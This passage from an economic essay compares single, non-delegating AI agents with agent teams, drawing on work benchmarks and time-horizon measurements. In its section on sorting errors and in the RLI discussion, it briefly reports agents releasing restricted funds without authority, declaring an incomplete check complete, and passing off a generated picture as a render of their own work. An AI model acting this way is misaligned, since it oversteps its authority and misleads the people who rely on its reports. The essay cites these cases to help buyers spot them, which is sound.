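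Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives a general model of such jobs. He named it after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task *i* has a quality *q*<sub>i</sub>, the share of the product's full value that survives the way someone did that task. Leaving out his terms for capital and scale, the expected value is the full value multiplied by every task's quality:

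value = *V* × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *q*<sub>n</sub>

Six tasks feed into the wholesaler's accounts and report. If each has a quality of 0.95, the result keeps 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, of its value. If tired staff miscount and the count's quality drops to 0.7, the result keeps 54%. Making the agent's five tasks perfect would raise that only to 70%. If the count is missing, its quality is zero and the result keeps none of its value.

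Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. By the same logic, adding agents to the desk work can't make up for a bad count. The model is too pessimistic if someone can fix the weak step later. If staff recount a shelf the next day, for example, the accounts are late but still useful.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks, which improves them and makes them more valuable. The wholesaler's bookkeeper could use some of the 41 hours saved to count the stock twice. If that raised the count's quality from 0.7 to 0.9, the accounts would keep 70% of their value instead of 54%, with no change to the agent. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, measures that add up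 the exposed tasks overstate how much labour AI will displace.

The order of the steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. A suitable step takes a person 8 units of time by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its output takes 6 units per attempt, but only 70% of attempts succeed, so the step takes an average of 6/0.7 ≈ 8.6 units with AI, which is longer than doing it by hand.

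If the two suitable steps are consecutive, the AI can do both before a person checks the result. That takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. If an unsuitable step separates them, the share of suitable steps is still 50%, but doing every step by hand takes the fewest units.

The wholesaler should therefore count its stock before the agent starts, and leave the approval and the signature until the end. The agent can then do its desk work in one run, and the owner can check everything in one sitting. If the count arrived halfway through, the agent would still handle the same 70% of the hours, but it would interrupt the owner more often.

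Hours can also mislead within a single task. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that success on routine cases doesn't show how much work remains, because the exceptions may take longer than average. Suppose 285 of the 300 bank transactions match immediately, and the other 15 take up half of the bookkeeper's six hours. An agent that returned those 15 to the bookkeeper would have handled 95% of the transactions but saved only half the time. The verdict *keep* assumes that the agent can resolve most of the 15 itself.

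Occasionally the hours freed understate the benefit. A study by Choi and Xie of 79 small and mid-sized firms, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), linked AI accounting software to a monthly close 7.5 days shorter, though accountants had moved only about 8.5% of their time away from data entry. The firms that adopted the software may have differed in other ways, but a small amount of work can delay a close for days.

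### How sorting goes wrong

Four mistakes make a non-delegating agent look more useful than it is.

Another agent or a person may be doing the work behind a tool. In the Ramp version of the accounting test, some tool calls started a separate agent loop and returned its result as an ordinary tool would. The wholesaler might subscribe to a price service whose staff phone the suppliers. Warning signs include a call that takes many minutes, a bill for tokens the agent didn't write, and answers to questions the agent never asked. The surest way to find out is to ask the tool's provider what happens after each call.

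The agent may mark a step as done when it lacks the authority to do it. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 balance because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. The wholesaler's agent might likewise treat a warehouse manager's "fine to pay" as the second approval. This error appears in the records as an approval with no name beside it, or with the name of someone who had no authority to give it.

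An incomplete search may look like a full one. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had recorded its clients' costs correctly. It found that two records agreed at zero and reported that the books needed no adjustment. It had never opened the document that set out the relevant rule, and it missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account. In a price comparison, the sign is an agent that confidently names the cheapest supplier without listing the suppliers it checked. A list of 200 suppliers with no broken links, missing prices or failed logins is also suspicious.

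Finally, the agent may forget an early instruction or finding late in a long run. In 7 of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues classified, the model worked something out correctly and then dropped or contradicted it. Suppose the owner says at the start that customers' deposits on pallets are not income. If the agent records the first deposits correctly but counts the later ones as sales in the report, it has probably forgotten the instruction. Comparing the first ten entries of each kind with the last ten is a quick way to catch this.

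## Which paid work a non-delegating agent can compete for and which it gives up

The verdicts for the wholesaler assumed that the agent could do the desk work well enough for the owner. Across the economy, an agent finds buyers only if its work is good enough to use in place of a person's and no delegating system does the same work much better, faster or more cheaply. Most tests of paid work compare AI systems only with people. How much we can learn from them about a non-delegating agent depends on whether the tested systems worked alone.

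### Scores on paid work

GDPval is OpenAI's set of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations in nine large US industries. According to the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, the professionals who helped develop the tasks had 14 years' experience on average. The answers are ordinary work products such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. One task is to produce a one-page plan of a touring band's stage that shows every microphone and monitor. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model's work beat or equalled an industry expert's in about 74% of comparisons.

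For a non-delegating agent, the most relevant version is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. It runs each model in an agent loop with a command line and web access, and its description mentions no subagents. Models receive Elo ratings, like those used in chess, based on blind comparisons between pairs of answers. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, while the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek. Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro were within 10 points of Opus, which is less than the margin of error. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they don't show how close any model comes to matching a person.

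A single agent can also do worse by stopping too soon. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test. Astra took 24 turns per task, Sol took 45, and two Claude models took 60. The models differ in other ways, but a buyer unhappy with a single agent's work could try making it work longer before paying for a team.

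Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder test because it uses whole freelance projects. It has 240, collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

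The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the new results to July, and stronger models have come out since.

In these systems, a separate critic agent opened each finished project, took screenshots and checked it against the client's brief, and the worker then revised it. The workers ran in Claude Code or Codex with few changes to the standard software, so they could probably start subagents too. A non-delegating agent could imitate the critic by reviewing its own files in a fresh context. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results but gives no figure, so it is unclear how much of the 15.8% one agent would achieve alone.

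Even with a critic, most of this work is not yet worth buying. If every project reached Fable 5's spending limit of $150, a buyer would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, while the freelancers charged $633 per project on average. The actual cost is lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but the buyer would also have to pay someone to spot the failures. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator.

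### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. An agent may finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve can be written as

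P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

The number *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. If *β* is 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and a third of 80-hour tasks.

In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because METR had few long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

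*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long people take are still estimates.

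METR has used several kinds of agent software, including ReAct, which is a plain single loop, and Claude Code, which can start subagents, so a time horizon alone doesn't show whether the agent used subagents. But subagents would help less on these tasks, because METR leaves out work that is trivial to divide. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Time horizons therefore measure long, connected work that suits one agent, and are weak evidence about broad searches.

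They are also a poor guide to work outside software. On the RLI, success did not fall as projects took people longer, so a buyer can learn more from the kind of work than from its length. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's original tasks and GDPval both give the agent clear instructions and most of what it needs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and the RLI improve, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

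Agents do worse when the work is less tidy. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

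Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Those extrapolations rely on a general index of model ability, so part of the gap may come from the index, and some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that an agent with a week-long horizon can take over a week of someone's ordinary work.

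A developer loses little by choosing an agent that never delegates if people have to break a job into short pieces and check each one, because those people are already doing what a lead agent would do. The disadvantage grows once systems can reliably break up a job by themselves.

### How much work needs neither a body nor a licence

The first two checks allow a rough estimate for the whole economy. Let *a* be the share of work that needs a body and *b* the share that needs a licence. Adding *a* and *b* counts work that needs both twice, so

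share needing neither = 1 − *a* − *b* + overlap

Nobody has measured the overlap between the two shares, but it can't be larger than the smaller share, and the sum of the shares minus the overlap can't exceed 100%. The share needing neither must therefore lie between max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*) and 1 − max(*a*, *b*).

The earlier sections give two candidates for *a*: the 46% of US working hours spent on physical tasks, and the 63% of whole jobs that fail the work-from-home test. The best available figure for *b* is the 21.6% of US workers who hold a licence.

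| Unit | Needs a body (*a*) | Needs a licence (*b*) | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 46% | 21.6% | 32–54% |
| Whole jobs | 63% | 21.6% | 15–37% |

The figures for hours are more useful for an agent that can take over part of a job, although they combine a share of hours with a share of people. They probably overstate the effect of licences. If licensed workers needed the licence for only a quarter of their time, *b* would be about 5% and the range would be 49–54%. The upper limit stays at 54% because it depends only on the larger share.

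Up to half of US working hours might therefore pass both checks. An agent could not do all of that work, because some of it involves close personal contact or approvals that need a particular person, though not a licence. Current agents also may not do the rest well. Multiplying 54% by the RLI's 15.8% would not reliably estimate the share they can do well, because the RLI contains many design and media projects and excludes customer service and tutoring.

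A delegating agent also has no body or licence, so the two kinds of agent differ mostly in context and breadth. These differences can't simply be subtracted from the total in the way that work requiring a body or licence can.

The shares are hard to estimate because official surveys record whether workers handle objects or hold licences, but not how much they have to keep in mind or whether twenty colleagues could finish sooner. Even a perfect survey could not produce fixed shares, because they depend on the deadline, the price and the model. When the owner wanted everything within an hour, the share of hours that the wholesaler's agent had to give up rose from 16% to 64%, although the agent and the tasks were the same. Counting all work that exceeds an agent's context as work it must give up would overstate the loss, because a team could not do some of it either, and one agent could do much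 of the rest by resetting its context.

### Sorting kinds of work

Sorting kinds of work one by one is more informative. The verdicts below use the lenient definition and compare a non-delegating agent with a system that delegates when it helps, so work marked *keep* may still need checking.

| Kind of work | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most software changes | Keep | Each result affects the next step |
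| Drafting and editing | Keep | The whole text has to fit together |
| Analysing a bounded set of documents | Keep | The material fits in context or divides between resets |
| Customer support | Keep | Each conversation has one history |
| Tutoring | Keep | Each pupil has one history |
| Step-by-step mathematics | Keep | Each step builds on earlier ones |
| Dividing budgets and planning calendars | Keep | One agent can see every request |
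| Online errands and everyday research | Keep at a cost | A few separate searches help |
| Large code migrations | Keep at a cost | Many files could change in parallel |
| Long literature reviews | Keep at a cost | Many papers to read |
| Reserved acts, such as signing a tax return | Prepare and hand back | Someone else has the authority |
| Fieldwork | Prepare and hand back, or give up | Someone has to be there |
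| Wide searches under a deadline | Give up | One loop is too slow |
| Running an organisation | Give up | Assigning work is the job |

The evidence that a single agent can compete is strongest for software changes. A single agent scored slightly higher than SAIGE, the system that delegates only when it predicts a benefit, on command-line work and on writing code repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 working alone also built complete web applications about as well as its medium-effort team, for less than half the price. The long time horizons METR reports come mainly from this kind of work.

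A non-delegating agent can also compete for drafting work. Report writing was one of the few kinds of RLI project that early agents did well, and a team that splits a document among writers has to make the parts consistent afterwards.

Document analysis is less clear-cut. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a team of agents had nearly twice the success of a single agent on financial analysis, which would justify *keep at a cost*. But both the team and the single agent had very small budgets, and much newer models gained almost nothing from subagents on accounting tasks. The verdict is therefore still *keep*, though the work needs checking, because GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on only 31% of attempts when Artificial Analysis tested reasoning over professional documents.

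In customer support, Anthropic's customers found that one agent with skills could replace a set of specialist subagents and sometimes answer faster. Astra scored 69% on a test of workflows across business software, so companies still need to catch many mistakes. If a customer wants a refund above the agent's limit, the agent hands that decision back to the company. A company can start 1,000 agents to serve 1,000 customers at once without any agent delegating to another.

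Tutoring has the same structure, though that similarity is the main reason for placing it here. A lesson moves at the pupil's speed, so a team could not make it much faster. One tutor that remembers all of last week's mistakes is also more useful than several that each remember some of them. Young children may also need an adult in the room, which would make that part of the job physical.

Ordinary calculations and proofs are a good fit for one agent, because in school maths, discussion among agents turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. Famous open problems are a worse fit, because a buyer in a hurry will want thousands of agents. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra holds the record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. The engineering newsletter Latent Space (2026) reports that it also scored 97.6%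 on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Neither score shows how much of the work a single agent loop did.

Most everyday online errands are small. One agent can fill in forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, which are among OpenAI's examples for Astra. But a single agent does less well on errands that require several separate searches. SAIGE beat the single agent by 12 points on everyday assistant tasks, the largest gap in those tests, so everyday online work moves from *keep* to *keep at a cost*.

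A code migration changes every part of a large program that relies on an old language or library. OpenAI designed Codex's searchable notes partly for long jobs like this, so context is not the main obstacle. If a company has 2,000 files to change and each takes ten minutes, one agent working without a break finishes in about two weeks, and twenty agents could finish in under a day. But if the company's engineers can review only 100 files a day, the migration takes 20 working days either way, and the verdict is closer to *keep*. If automatic tests can approve most of the changes, the twenty agents are faster again.

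Not delegating also hurts literature reviews less than it first appears to. On in-depth research, SAIGE beat the single agent by only three points. One agent can screen thousands of abstracts with bounded model calls, then read the most relevant papers itself and write the review with all its notes in context. Some medical reviews require two independent people to screen every study, so the agent has to leave that step to them.

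Running an organisation is mostly delegation, because a manager decides who does what and makes sure they do it. An agent could write the plan and leave its principal to assign the work, but directing employees through its principal every day would effectively be delegation. A non-delegating agent can still compete for some management work. In the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, one coordinator, which only had to decide what each person would get, divided a research budget and ordered software changes better than groups of separate agents did.

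A non-delegating agent gives up wide searches unless the buyer divides the work. A buyer with 3,000 contracts and one night to read them can start 3,000 agents, give each one contract and combine the answers with an ordinary program. No agent recruits another, but the buyer has to know in advance how to divide the work. This works well for contracts but badly for an investigation in which each discovery changes where to look next. It also wouldn't help a designer whose main worry is the number of decision-makers at work, since thousands of agents would still be running.

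### How the boundary could move

Some of these conclusions may change soon. One view is that stronger models will need teams less because they leave less room for improvement on any fixed task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, find that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent's success exceeds a certain level, but they present this as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal law.

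METR's trend supports the same view. If the length of task that an agent can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, and jobs that developers now divide because one agent loses track of them would fit within a single run. But the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold increase in horizon may therefore be a large or a small improvement, depending on where it starts.

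The counterargument is that a team of agents can use the better model too. Latent Space found that Astra could keep a single thread coherent over billions of tokens and could also direct and evaluate subagents, so the same improvement helps both single agents and teams. Buyers also tend to ask for more as models get better. A company that once wanted a bug fixed may next want a whole product, and then several versions of it to choose from.

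If adding agents keeps bringing useful gains, delegating systems could far outperform single agents in markets that reward speed or scale. Suppose two firms search for the same security flaw and only the first to report it gets paid. A team of agents that takes half as long gets the whole payment, even if its report is no better. Speed brings a similar advantage in trading on news, bidding for a company and publishing a discovery.

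These views conflict less when quality and speed are considered separately. Better models can let a single agent match a team's quality on a given task, because nobody can do better than a perfect result, but several agents can still finish divisible work sooner than one equally fast agent. Single agents are therefore likely to become more competitive for contracts, software changes and reports that people can wait for, while urgent searches remain with teams. The dispute over whether very large teams solve harder problems matters mainly for research and for products where customers can keep asking for more ambitious versions.

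### What a developer would lose

A buyer's loss from using one agent depends mostly on the cost of waiting. Noam Brown's rule of thumb was that four agents take half the time at twice the cost. If that pattern continues, *n* agents take 1/√*n* of the time at √*n* times the price. Suppose one agent charges *p* and takes *T* hours, and each hour's delay costs the buyer *d*. If the quality is equal, the buyer's total cost with *n* agents is

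*p*√*n* + *dT*/√*n*

This is lowest when *n* = *dT*/*p*. One agent is therefore the best choice if waiting for it costs no more than paying for it. For a job that takes one agent 12 hours and costs $60, the results are:

| Cost of each hour's delay | Best number of agents | Total with one agent | Total with the best team | Loss from not delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $120 | $120 | $0 |
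| $20 | 4 | $300 | $240 | $60 |
| $500 | 16 | $6,060 | $1,740 | $4,320 |

The formula gives 100 agents for the last row, but Brown's figures extend only to about sixteen, so the table stops there. The pattern holds only for work that divides well. On the web applications that Vals AI tested, Opus's teams were slower than Opus alone, so a buyer would have lost nothing by using Opus alone.

A developer can keep customers who are in no great hurry by charging less to make up for their small losses. Discounts can't win back urgent work, however. The developer would have to work for free to compensate the buyer in the middle row, and even a free agent would leave the buyer in the last row far worse off.

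A developer that charges by the token and offers only single agents loses revenue even when customers are just as happy with one agent, because a team uses more tokens. A medium-effort Opus team costs 2.2 times as much as Opus alone. Suppose customers would use a team for a fifth of their jobs, and every job costs the same when one agent does it. If the jobs would bring in $100 with single agents, a developer that offers teams earns $80 + $44 = $124. One that offers only single agents earns $100 (19% less) if customers accept them, and $80 (35% less) if customers take that fifth of the work elsewhere.

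The loss of profit could be much smaller, because teams also use more of the developer's computing power. If computing power is scarce, the developer can sell what it saves to other customers. But a customer that needs teams for only a few jobs may prefer a single supplier for everything, and the developer would then lose that customer's routine work too, including work that its agent does just as well.

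The developer of a non-delegating agent seems likely to lose the most customers for security searches, urgent reviews of company records, very large research projects and products marketed as able to run a business on their own. The developer would also lose customers who want a physical or licensed job handled entirely for them.

The loss looks smallest where someone uses the agent directly and its steps depend on one another, as in fixing code, revising a document, learning algebra or sorting out a bill. In these markets, the developer can serve more customers by running a separate agent for each one. It could also sell both delegating and non-delegating agents. That would protect most of its revenue, but it would limit any safety benefit to the customers who chose the non-delegating kind.
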